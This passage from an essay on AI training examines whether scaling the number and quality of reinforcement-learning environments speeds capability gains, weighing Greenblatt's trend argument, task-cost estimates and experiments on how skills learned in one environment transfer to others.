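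Most of the other published support also comes from Alibaba. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, by Fang, Cai and colleagues, links the range of a model's skill with software tools to the diversity of its training environments. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model simulates about 4,000 environments by predicting how each would respond. Agents trained in these simulations gained 4.3 points on one test and 7.1 on another. Outside the company, the organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents* listed the structure, fidelity and diversity of environments alongside model size, data and compute as things to scale. This shows the idea has support among researchers, but it isn't a measurement.

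### Why more tasks may not teach adaptation

Zhang and colleagues offer a reason to expect variety to matter even when the amount of training stays the same. Suppose an agent practises a thousand purchases on a copy of one shopping site, where clicking "buy" places the order immediately. It can earn full marks with one fixed procedure, but that procedure fails on a site that holds the order until the customer confirms it by email. Nothing in the training rewarded the agent for finding out which rules applied. If it had practised the same thousand purchases across hundreds of sites with different rules, no single procedure would have scored well, and RL would have favoured checking what each click did.

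They put the argument in mathematical terms. Let V(E) be the average score an agent reaches on the tasks of environment E after a fixed number of steps in which to adapt. Adding tasks to one environment, E₀, trains the agent to raise V(E₀). A general agent needs a high average of V(E) across the whole range of environments. The mismatch between the two is

Δ = average over E of |V(E) − V(E₀)|.

The absolute value prevents better scores in some environments from cancelling worse scores in others. If environments differ in ways that affect the score, Δ can be above zero, and an agent that does well in E₀ may do badly elsewhere. This also applies to a developer who cares about only one program. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on many slight variants of the program so that the agent doesn't fail when a menu moves.

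The formula leaves open whether adding tasks can improve adaptation. Raising V(E₀) may raise the other scores too, and a language model has already read about many programs before RL begins. Experiments are needed to measure Δ, and their position paper has none. They largely accept that more tasks may be enough when an agent will always work under the same rules, and that careful human design is often the fastest way to good environments. They claim a special role for environment scaling only where an agent must adapt to new rules.

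### What would follow if the view is right

In the earlier example, two developers used the same FLOP on RL, one in ten environments and the other in a thousand. If environments drive capability in their own right, the second model should do clearly better in environments its developer held out of training, and adding tasks to the ten environments shouldn't close the gap. If new environments increasingly resemble old ones, the early gains should also be larger than the later ones. *EnvFactory* (2026) shows this pattern on a small scale.

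People who think environments only keep progress on its existing trend could accept all of this, because developers have been adding environments for as long as they have used RL on language models. The two views differ in their predictions when environments and compute grow at different rates. If environments drive capability in their own right, a developer that suddenly obtained a hundred times as many distinct environments would make a larger scaling step than expected from its FLOP, while a developer that multiplied its RL compute but reused its old environments would fall short of the trend.

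If environments teach only narrow skills, gains should stay close to the programs and kinds of task used in training. Barnett and colleagues' forecast requires models to improve on software unlike anything they have practised with, and to need fewer attempts to work out how an unfamiliar program behaves. The forecast would be wrong if a hundredfold increase in distinct environments, at equal FLOP, left scores on such software unchanged.

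## The view that environments only keep progress on its existing trend

Better environments could improve models without speeding up AI progress beyond its recent pace, if that pace already includes gains of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025).

Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher, was answering people who thought developers had multiplied their RL compute while training in poor environments, because good ones are hard to obtain quickly. They expected that once developers had good environments, RL would work properly and capabilities would jump well above the trend.

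Greenblatt agrees that better environments will drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two. He doubts they will cause a jump above the trend, because he thinks they also drove a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025 and so are "already priced into the existing trend". In his account, a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which seems, to the people working on it, big enough to break the trend. Progress would have slowed without these advances, so companies need a supply of promising new ideas just to keep up the pace. They have had one because they keep increasing their effort exponentially.

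The trend he relies on comes largely from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Progress that only stayed on this trend would still be fast, since extrapolating it gives models that can do half of all month-long software tasks by about 2028, provided the tasks are self-contained and easy to check.

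Greenblatt accepts that a breakthrough in making environments could break the trend, but he thinks such breaks are rare. He counts perhaps two in about 20 years: deep learning at scale, beginning with the image-recognition model AlexNet, and possibly large-scale pre-training, beginning with GPT-1. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably pushed 2025 somewhat above trend, but by less than those two breakthroughs did.

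### Late improvements and botched runs

One objection is that companies had only just begun to improve the quality of their environments, so better environments can't explain the gains of 2024 and 2025, and most of their effect is still to come. Greenblatt replies that the people and money now going into environments come from other projects that were nearly as productive. Companies have always moved effort towards whatever looked most promising, and the trend already reflects that. He concedes that progress would exceed the trend if good environments were largely untapped and a much better use of resources than the alternatives, but he sees little public evidence for this.

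His reply depends on companies having already roughly balanced their spending, but the $1 billion Anthropic reportedly discussed suggests at least one company was planning a larger shift than he had in mind. Greenblatt thought a company might reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments, which would be $300 million of the roughly $6 billion he estimated Anthropic was spending in 2025. Anthropic's fast-growing total spending accounts for some of the difference, and a planned budget doesn't prove that the returns were high.

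In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov expects companies to take about as long to do RL well as they took to match OpenAI's chatbot, which would delay the results until 2026 or 2027. Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up, and Google took more than two years to produce a competitive chatbot. But earlier techniques also took time to spread, and their late gains are part of the trend that Greenblatt extrapolates.

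Another objection is that companies have been botching their largest training runs and will progress quickly once they stop. Greenblatt expects the mistakes to continue, because a company gets only one or a few attempts at its largest scale, often on new hardware, and by the time it has learned to train well at that scale it is already moving to a larger one. He also argues that the mistakes probably set a company back by no more than about half a year. They can hardly waste more than a factor of four in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods), because a company losing more than that would do better to train at a quarter of the scale until it had fixed the problems. He estimates that a fourfold increase in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress.

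Fourfold growth in half a year is 16-fold growth in a year. To put capabilities a full year ahead of the trend, better environments would therefore have to be worth 16 times as much training compute, on top of the improvements that normally arrive in that time. The fourfold limit doesn't apply to environments, though. It assumes that a company with a faulty large run can fall back on a smaller run that works, which doesn't help when the environments haven't been built.

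### Companies that can't hire fast enough

A commenter on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* compares Greenblatt's reasoning to the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect all available information. The commenter doubts that the theory holds for AI companies, which are short of people and of capacity to test ideas. A trader can buy an underpriced share within seconds, but a laboratory that notices a shortage of good environments has to find specialists, supervise them and check their work. It may know for a year that environments would be a better investment than more compute and still be unable to act on it.

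Greenblatt makes much the same point himself. In a reply to another commenter, he expects spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because companies have an industrial process for buying compute and no equivalent for environments. If so, environments could be scarce relative to compute, and ending the shortage would bring an unusually large gain. But hiring is difficult, so the shortage would also clear slowly. If that took three years, it would add only a little to progress each year, which would be hard to distinguish from the trend.

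### How much compute a task uses

How much compute a shortage of good environments wastes depends partly on how much compute each task uses. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) work this out for Mechanize in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. With a fixed budget, a developer can buy a few carefully built tasks or many cheap ones, but the cheap ones tend to give a weaker training signal and to resemble one another. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would favour quality and pay "a few thousand dollars" for each task used to train their flagship models.

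They assumed that a rollout would take 500,000 tokens the following year. An attempt at a problem in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding tasks, takes about 20,000, but in their experience the hardest RL tasks already took about 100,000, and lengths were growing about fivefold a year. They priced tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged customers for the output of its model Grok 4, reasoning that a laboratory could sell the same computing time instead of training with it. The group of 64 rollouts comes from DeepSeek-R1.

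500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task in one training run

$480 × 5 uses in research and production runs = $2,400 per task

A laboratory that spends $2,400 of compute on a task has little reason to save money by buying a bad task for $100. Erdil and colleagues compare doing so to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They expected the price of a task to rise in proportion to the compute spent on it.

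Greenblatt agreed with the direction but thought the estimate of what companies would spend on the average task within a year was too high by "maybe 10x or more". He expected many RL tasks to be short, and said the prices charged to customers can easily be three times what the computing costs the company. Correcting for that markup alone reduces $2,400 to $800. A commenter, jsd, pointed out that hard coding tasks often run to millions of tokens, which would raise the cost again. Greenblatt accepted that the two estimates are much closer for the hardest tasks.

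Greenblatt estimates in his essay that the compute for a hard coding task costs $10 to $1,000. Redwood Research, where he works, also published the essay on its blog, and a commenter there said this range was too low by one or two orders of magnitude.

| Estimate | Rollouts per task | Cost per rollout | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 320 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt | 100–1,000 | $0.10–1 | $10–1,000 |
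| Commenter on the Redwood Research blog | about 10,000 | $0.10–1 (Greenblatt's figure) | $1,000–10,000 |

The commenter multiplies 100 training steps by 100 rollouts, which would be right only if the same task were used at every step. Large runs draw on many tasks, so the product is probably too high.

The price forecast looks too high as well. In early 2026, about halfway through the forecast period, Barber and Denain heard prices of $200–2,000 per task. A few thousand dollars was above that range, and a tenth of that was near the bottom of it. Later in 2026, Mechanize's own staff described a market that had not moved towards quality as the company had predicted. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Niederman, Yang and Erdil write that laboratories buy RL tasks cheaply and in very large numbers. Erdil says that a run typically uses each task only a couple of times, because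 more repetition would leave too little diversity for the model to generalise, so the compute spent on each task is "kind of small". He now applies the comparison with tyres to evaluations, the tests that laboratories run repeatedly on successive versions of a model.

The forecast was wrong, but the reasoning behind it still holds. If each task uses little compute, a bad task wastes little, so buying cheap ones makes sense. But many cheap tasks can be too alike, and then the collection as a whole is wasteful even if no single task is.

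### When more environments help most

Erdil and colleagues call data and compute complementary, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. An invented example makes this concrete. Let *C* be the amount of compute and *E* the amount of useful environments, number and quality combined, and let output be their harmonic mean:

output = 2 × *C* × *E* / (*C* + *E*)

One developer has plenty of compute and few environments (*C* = 4, *E* = 1), and another has the reverse (*C* = 1, *E* = 4). Both start with an output of 1.6.

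| Change | Start at *C* = 4, *E* = 1 | Start at *C* = 1, *E* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments double | 2.67 (+67%) | 1.78 (+11%) |
| Compute doubles | 1.78 (+11%) | 2.67 (+67%) |
| Both double | 3.20 (+100%) | 3.20 (+100%) |

If compute and environments always double together, output doubles each time. Someone who looked only at FLOP would predict capability correctly and might wrongly conclude that environments don't matter. Greenblatt's view fits this row of the table. Environments contribute to every step, and without them the first developer would gain 11% instead of 100%, but they cause no jump as long as they keep pace with compute.

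A FLOP count misses a large gain when environments have fallen behind and then catch up. The first developer's output rises 67% with no change in compute. No increase in compute could have matched that, because with *E* = 1 output can never reach 2, however large *C* becomes. For the developer who already has plenty of environments, doubling them raises output only as much as 14% more compute would, a gain that a forecaster could safely ignore.

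The harmonic mean is only one way to represent complementarity, and nobody has measured *C* and *E* on a common scale, but spending gives an indirect clue to how much environments add. A company that can freely buy more of either will shift money towards environments until an extra dollar spent on them is worth no more than an extra dollar spent on compute. In this example, the share of its budget that goes to environments then equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more environments. Greenblatt's ratio of one to ten makes that share about 9%, and doubling the environments would raise output by about 5%. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study published on Patel's website, proposes similar research that would use what laboratories pay data suppliers and environment makers to estimate what the data is worth.

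The inference fails if laboratories can't hire enough people to build the environments they want. A low share of spending would then reflect that shortage, and the true gain might be closer to 67% than to 5%. Greenblatt and the people who expect a jump therefore disagree most about how easily laboratories can expand their supply of environments.

### On trend and still uncounted

Greenblatt's claim is about capability over time, which is a separate matter from whether FLOP captures the contribution of environments. On his figures, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. If actual training compute grows fourfold, better methods and data must supply the other factor of four. Progress could stay on trend for years while a FLOP count missed half of the doublings in effective compute.

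Since 2024, AI capability and compute have grown at different rates. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post arguing that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, reports that compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year and that horizons grew at about the same rate, doubling every seven months. In 2024 and 2025 horizons doubled about every three and a half months, though compute costs rose no faster than before. After two years at the faster rate, horizons are about ten times longer than they would be on the old trend. Better environments may explain some of the speedup, but so may other changes in training. The post also mentions Toby Ord's view that the main driver was inference scaling, or letting models use more compute on each answer.

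Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. This makes "the existing trend" ambiguous. The arrival of RL looks like a break from the years before 2024, but if the trend is drawn from 2024 and 2025 alone, further gains from RL could be large and still count as on trend.

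Greenblatt has since changed his forecast. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 and now expected it to be "a decent amount faster". One of his reasons was that better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work on a long task, could get more out of models than he had thought. His revision weakens the general expectation that new advances merely maintain the pace, though it doesn't confirm the prediction of a jump from better environments.

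Individual companies can also make large scaling steps while the industry as a whole follows a smooth trend. A developer that has fallen behind because it lacks good environments could buy several thousand and catch up with the leaders in one release. Its new model would be far more capable than its previous one, with little change in FLOP, even though the best models across the industry would still be on trend.

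### How much of the unexplained progress is data

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods as the progress that compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the FLOP, software has improved tenfold. This measure doesn't show whether the gain came from a better network design, cleaner text or more varied environments. It can even include compute that the FLOP estimate leaves out, such as the compute a large model uses to generate training data for a smaller one.

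Epoch AI's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Environments are part of post-training, which researchers have measured least. Nearly all the estimates mainly reflect pre-training, because companies publish too little about the compute they use after that stage. Anthropic has given a figure of threefold a year for post-training, which it calls informal and does not explain.

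Several breakdowns of AI progress give better algorithms a limited role. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the adoption of a well-tuned Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), thinks better data has mattered far more than most of the algorithmic changes of recent years, and that analyses of FLOP miss its effect. He counts the switch to RL as the main exception, but adds that it depends vitally on the training data.

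*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests instead that much of the apparent software progress may come from applying a few old ideas with more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared older and newer designs in small training runs and found that the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with scale, from 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about leading models rely on extrapolation to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also took their figure for data from earlier studies instead of measuring it.

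*Pretraining progress is mostly data* measures how much newer text and newer model-building recipes each contribute. The study combined seven published recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public collections of text from the same years. It trained models from scratch on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute and the newer recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. Counted in doublings, data supplied about two-thirds of the two gains. That split is approximate, because the two changes together gave about a 15-fold gain, not the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying them.

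The study's largest runs used about 300,000 times less compute than DeepSeek's pre-training, and according to the study, small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text. It also covers only pre-training on web text, so its two-thirds figure doesn't include any contribution from RL environments. The closest post-training figure in Epoch AI's list is a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on tests such as GPQA. That figure combines the effects of the new training method, the tasks and the graders, and nobody has yet separated them.

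## The view that environments teach narrow skills, and the tests of transfer

Some people expect better environments to cause a jump in capability and others expect them to sustain the trend, but both groups assume that training in environments improves models' general abilities. Sceptics think a model that trains on a copy of Slack mostly gets better at Slack, and they see evidence for this in what laboratories buy.

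### The argument from what laboratories buy

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, two months before he put it to Amodei. He wrote that laboratories are trying to "bake in a bunch of skills", such as navigating a browser or writing financial models in Excel. He argued that people don't need a special training phase to rehearse every program they might ever use. So either models will soon learn on the job, "making all this pre-baking pointless", or they won't, in which case he thinks AI that can do most human work isn't close.

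Patel illustrates the point with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a standard problem and it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer misses what makes the biologist valuable, because she could adjust to slides that another laboratory prepared differently without anyone building a new training programme.

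One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace whole jobs. It gives less support to his inference from the purchases, because even a laboratory with a fast-learning model would save money by teaching it Excel once.

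Another reply is that the environments are a crude way to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem. He adds that automating an AI researcher doesn't require teaching a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills. However, laboratories also sell to consultants, so they could have bought the PowerPoint environments for the revenue.

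Amodei disputed the comparison with people, telling Patel that a model starts from random weights, whereas a human brain starts with structure from evolution. He places pre-training and RL somewhere between evolution and a person's learning over a lifetime, and thinks models do their fast learning from their prompt, which can run to a million tokens. On this account, a model can need an enormous amount of practice during training and still adapt quickly afterwards. If he is right, a trained model should cope well with software it has never practised on, which researchers can test with held-out environments.

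### Environments modelled on benchmarks

Public test scores are poor evidence of whether skills transfer, because laboratories can aim their training at the tests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that he had lost trust in benchmarks for this reason. He noted that benchmarks and RL both need results a program can check, so teams at the laboratories "inevitably construct environments adjacent to" the areas that benchmarks cover, and the model becomes unusually strong in those areas.

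Training on environments that resemble a benchmark can raise scores without using any of the test questions. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks on a mock shopping site, and a laboratory orders 5,000 different training tasks on a site with the same menus and the same way of submitting an answer. Some of the improvement will come from skills that help on any shopping site, and some from knowing this layout and what this grader accepts. The benchmark score combines the two, and a test on a site with a different layout would begin to separate them.

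Karpathy questions what scores mean, but he doesn't dismiss RL. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes another passage from the same review. In it Karpathy credits RL on mathematics and coding puzzles with teaching models to break problems into intermediate steps, a strategy that nobody wrote into the training and that should help with many kinds of problem.

According to *AI in 2025* (2025), a review of the year for people who work on AI safety, apparent progress is "an unknown mixture" of real gains in general capability, test material that leaked into training data, and "benchmaxxing" (doing well on a small fixed set of examples instead of generalising). Researchers can separate these by choosing the training environments themselves and testing on tasks outside them. So far they have done this mostly with small open models.

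### New tasks, harder tasks and new environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with three and seven billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested them in five: WebShop (shopping online), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft recipes), ALFWorld (doing household chores described in text) and BabyAI (following instructions in a simple grid world). Scores are out of 100 and averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

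| Average gain over the untrained model | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the training environment | +51 | +41 |
| Hard tasks, after practice on easy ones only | +45 | +40 |
| Environments absent from training | +3.3 | +3.4 |

Xi and colleagues give the averages for unseen environments. The others are averages of their scores for each environment.

On new tasks in familiar environments, the gains were large but uneven. The larger model's score rose from 26.6 to 92.0 in ALFWorld but only from 31.2 to 46.1 in SearchQA.

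The result was similar for harder tasks. Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks by how well the larger model did on them before training, then trained one version only on the easy group. In WebShop, this raised its score on the hard group from 17.4 to 77.5. Across the five environments, it averaged 62 on hard tasks, compared with 23 before training and 68 for a version that had practised on hard tasks directly. So a model can learn most of what it needs for a piece of software's hard tasks by practising on its easy ones.

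Little of this improvement carried over to other environments. Each of the two models was trained separately in five environments and tested each time in the other four. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 results and fell in 12. The biggest gain, 18.5 points, came when the larger model was trained on SearchQA and tested on WebShop. Before training, it tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for the key details.

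The biggest loss was also on WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of valid actions that BabyAI supplies at every step, which the model may have learned to depend on. But the smaller model trained with the same list and gained 13 points on WebShop, so the list can't be the whole explanation. Because scores moved this much in both directions, the average gain of three points is a poor guide to the effect of any particular environment.

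A second training environment didn't reliably help. The larger model scored 38.3 on WebShop after training in TextCraft, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. The order also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training in the opposite order.

The models did keep what they had learned. The larger model scored 86.5 on WebShop after mastering it, and still scored 86.3 after then training in TextCraft. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mixture of them. This is close to what Patel describes, since a developer could add skills one at a time without losing the earlier ones, but each would do little for the model elsewhere.

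### Which environments did the least damage elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, found worse transfer in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes without getting them stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). They did each run three times.

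The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had no skill there to lose. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting versions. They trained one with 20 steps of RL on WebShop, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

Of the 18 results in environments outside training, 16 were lower than before. For the fine-tuned version, RL raised success in the training environment by 36 points on average and lowered it elsewhere by about four. Some of that loss is probably forgetting. Both versions had recently been trained on WebShop, for example, and those newly learned skills may have been easier to lose than the long-established abilities of an ordinary released model. That may help explain why Xi and colleagues saw small average gains instead.

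Liu and colleagues then identified two properties of an environment that went with smaller losses. **State information richness** is how much the agent has to read at each step, measured as the average number of characters in the text describing the current state. **Planning complexity** is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions. They measured it as the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50. Both measurements came from 128 attempts per environment by the fine-tuned version. To compare transfer, they ranked the trained models in each unseen environment and added up the ranks, so a model that came first in all three would score 3.

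| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both properties. WebShop has a lot to read but needs little planning, and ALFWorld has little to read. Four environments are very little evidence for a pattern like this, and Liu and colleagues call it "indicative rather than conclusive".

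Another weakness of the planning measure is that it mostly counts failures. In the main test, the fine-tuned version solved about 14% of Sokoban puzzles. At that rate, failed attempts would account for 43 of the 44 steps, and the solved puzzles would have taken about seven steps each. An environment can therefore score high on planning complexity because this model is bad at it, even if the successful plans are short.

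Liu and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that a model loses less elsewhere when it has learned less in training. Training on ALFWorld had raised the fine-tuned version's success on ALFWorld by 61 points, while training on Sokoban had raised its success on Sokoban by only 36. When they doubled the Sokoban training, the gain rose to 68 points and Sokoban kept its place in the ranking.

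Realism didn't predict transfer either. The model did better at SciWorld after practicing on Sokoban's abstract grid (13%) than after practicing in ALFWorld (10%), although ALFWorld's household chores look much more like laboratory work. If this held for commercial environments, a developer who wanted general ability would have little reason to pay extra for a faithful copy of Slack, unless they also wanted the model to be good at Slack itself.

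Reading load is easier to change than planning, so Liu and colleagues tested its effect. In half of the attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall. After this training, success in unseen environments was on average 2.8 points higher than after ordinary training, but 14 of the 15 results were still below the score before training.

Another experiment shows that the method with the best results in the training environment can do worse elsewhere. The version that had practised WebShop was then trained in ALFWorld, either with or without writing out its reasoning before each action. Without reasoning, its success rate was 77% in ALFWorld and 0.8% in WebShop. With reasoning, it was 73% in ALFWorld and 15.2% in WebShop.

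### Surge AI's test

Surge AI, mentioned earlier as a supplier of environments, ran a similar test on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters. Surge trained it on office-style tasks in 27 categories that involve spreadsheets, calendars, search and file systems. A task typically takes 25 to 40 or more tool calls, and a program grades the final state. Surge then measured how often the model succeeded on a single attempt.

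| Test | What it covers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Surge's own held-out tasks | Same collection as the training tasks | +17.3 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across several applications | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with a simulated customer | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | +3.5 |

The gains shrink as the tests become less like the training, as a sceptic would expect, but they don't vanish. The largest part of the outside evidence is on a harder kind of task than WebShop or BabyAI. The comparison between rows is rough because a five-point gain on one test may be harder to achieve than a ten-point gain on another, so the tests themselves, rather than their difference from the training, could explain some of the decline.

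Surge has a commercial interest in a good result, because buyers mainly want to know whether practice in its environments transfers. The company states that the three public tests share nothing with the training tasks and that it didn't use them to tune the training or choose the final version. But it calls its training collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", after the public test on which the model gained most. The name suggests that Surge modelled the collection on that benchmark, which is the practice Karpathy complained about. The gains of 5.3 points on τ²-Bench and 3.5 points on BFCL-V4 are therefore better evidence of transfer.

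The published gains came from the whole training recipe, not RL alone. With pass-or-fail scoring, the original model earned a reward on only 16.8% of the training tasks in four attempts, too few to learn from. Surge fine-tuned it on examples and then gave partial credit for each requirement an attempt met, which raised the share to 82.7%.

The changes in the model's behaviour that Surge describes give a reason to expect some general improvement. In one held-out task, the model had to compare four reports with a library catalogue and write a list of changes. Before RL, it collected the right evidence but never wrote the file. Afterwards, it wrote the file and checked it. It also began to make several independent tool calls at once. Finishing a job and looking things up in parallel are useful in almost any application.

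### Different tasks in the same environment

Such habits may explain why a single, very plain environment can produce wide gains. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models in a sandbox, an isolated computer with a command line and Python. They asked the models ordinary questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and exam material, but stored the texts as files, often among unrelated ones, so the model had to find and read the right file before answering.

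They then tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the same sandbox on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following. Its scores rose by 10 points on average. Its mathematics score rose from 32.5 to 53.3, although the training included no mathematics benchmark.

Much of that gain came from learning to use the sandbox at all. Before training, the model scored 46.0 in mathematics when it wrote out an answer directly and 32.5 when it used the sandbox. It took an average of 24 turns per task before training and seven afterward. Its mathematics score after training was 20.8 points above its untrained score with the sandbox, but only 7.3 points above its untrained score without it. A coding model with 30 billion parameters, which could already use the sandbox, gained 2.3 points on average, nearly all from long documents.

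Cheng and colleagues also trained the small model on other kinds of task, using the sandbox each time.

| Practice tasks | Average change across the six subjects | Change on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with the texts stored as files | +10.0 | +1.6 |
| The same questions, with the texts in the prompt | +5.4 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | +8.0 | +4.0 |
| Software engineering | +0.2 | +6.2 |

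Practice on software engineering helped most with software engineering and did almost nothing for the six other subjects. Practice on questions about stored files helped widely. The model used the same kind of computer in both cases, so the tasks made the difference. This complicates the claim that broad ability requires environments with different rules, since changing the tasks was enough to raise transfer from almost none to a good deal. If larger models behave the same way, the result should also worry a laboratory that spends most of its environment budget on coding and expects general ability.

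### From small models to frontier models

Larger models may not behave the same way. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared models of several sizes using one training method. They turned programming problems into about 13,000 small environments. A problem might ask for the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target. Instead of writing a program to find it, the model calls a tool that reveals one entry at a time and has to work out which entries to check.

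Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and tested them on six outside benchmarks, including customer service, household chores and logic puzzles. The average gain was 2.8 points for the model with 7 billion parameters, 4.6 for the 14-billion model and 7.3 for the 32-billion model, which they take as evidence that larger models generalise better. The 72-billion model gained only 4.1, but it had half as many training steps and the highest starting scores. Transfer was still small compared with what the models learned in training. The 32-billion model gained 51 points on generated environments it hadn't seen, seven times its average gain on the outside benchmarks.

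The same environments taught narrower skills when Du and colleagues used them to produce examples for imitation. After fine-tuning on 10,000 correct solutions, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 36 points on the generated environments but lost one point on the outside benchmarks. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts produced a gain of 5.6 points on the outside benchmarks. A laboratory that can't run large-scale RL may therefore get less general ability from the same environments, depending on where its examples come from.

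The evidence for small open models is fairly consistent. RL in one environment transfers well to new and harder tasks in that environment, but poorly to other software unless both require a shared skill such as searching or managing files. Frontier models could transfer more or less than this. They already know how to use a browser and a command line, so they can't make the easy gains that Cheng and colleagues found in their smallest model. But they may draw broader lessons from the same practice, as the comparison of model sizes suggests up to 32 billion parameters. Their developers also train them in many environments together, while these experiments used one at a time. Experiments that vary the number of environments are closer to how frontier models are trained.

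Amodei says his company already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them, though he allows that it might not cover everything. He gave no figures. To test the claim, a laboratory would have to train a frontier model, try it on software unlike anything in its training, and publish its gains on both the familiar and the unfamiliar software. Outsiders can't easily run that test because most environments are private. A researcher who builds a test around an unfamiliar program can't know whether the laboratory has already bought a copy to train on.

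## Experiments that vary the number of environments

A laboratory could measure how the number of environments affects capability by training copies of one model on ten, a hundred and a thousand environments, using the same compute for each copy, and testing all the copies in environments not used in training. Since late 2025, researchers have run small versions of this experiment on open models, with conflicting results.

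Experiments of this kind are older than today's language models. In December 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates. They trained agents on sets of levels of different sizes and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on only a few levels memorised them, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. DeepMind's adaptive agent, from 2023, learned in a simulated three-dimensional world where a program changed the rules as well as the layout. It could work out an unfamiliar game within a few attempts, and it did better when trained on larger pools of games.

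A new Procgen level keeps the rules of its game, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition it is a new task rather than a new environment. The adaptive agent encountered new environments as well as new tasks. The Procgen agents and the adaptive agent all learned to play from scratch. A language model starts RL with broad knowledge from pre-training, so it might need fewer environments or gain less from each.

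### From one kind of puzzle to 256

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues ran the experiment with language models in *RLVE* (2026). They wrote 400 small environments by hand, each a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. One gives the model a list of numbers to sort. Another gives it the derivative of a function to integrate, and the answer is easy to check by differentiating it. Others use Sudoku grids, routes through networks and questions from programming contests. The model replies in a single message, can't run code and has nothing to explore, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition these are closer to 400 kinds of task than to 400 environments.

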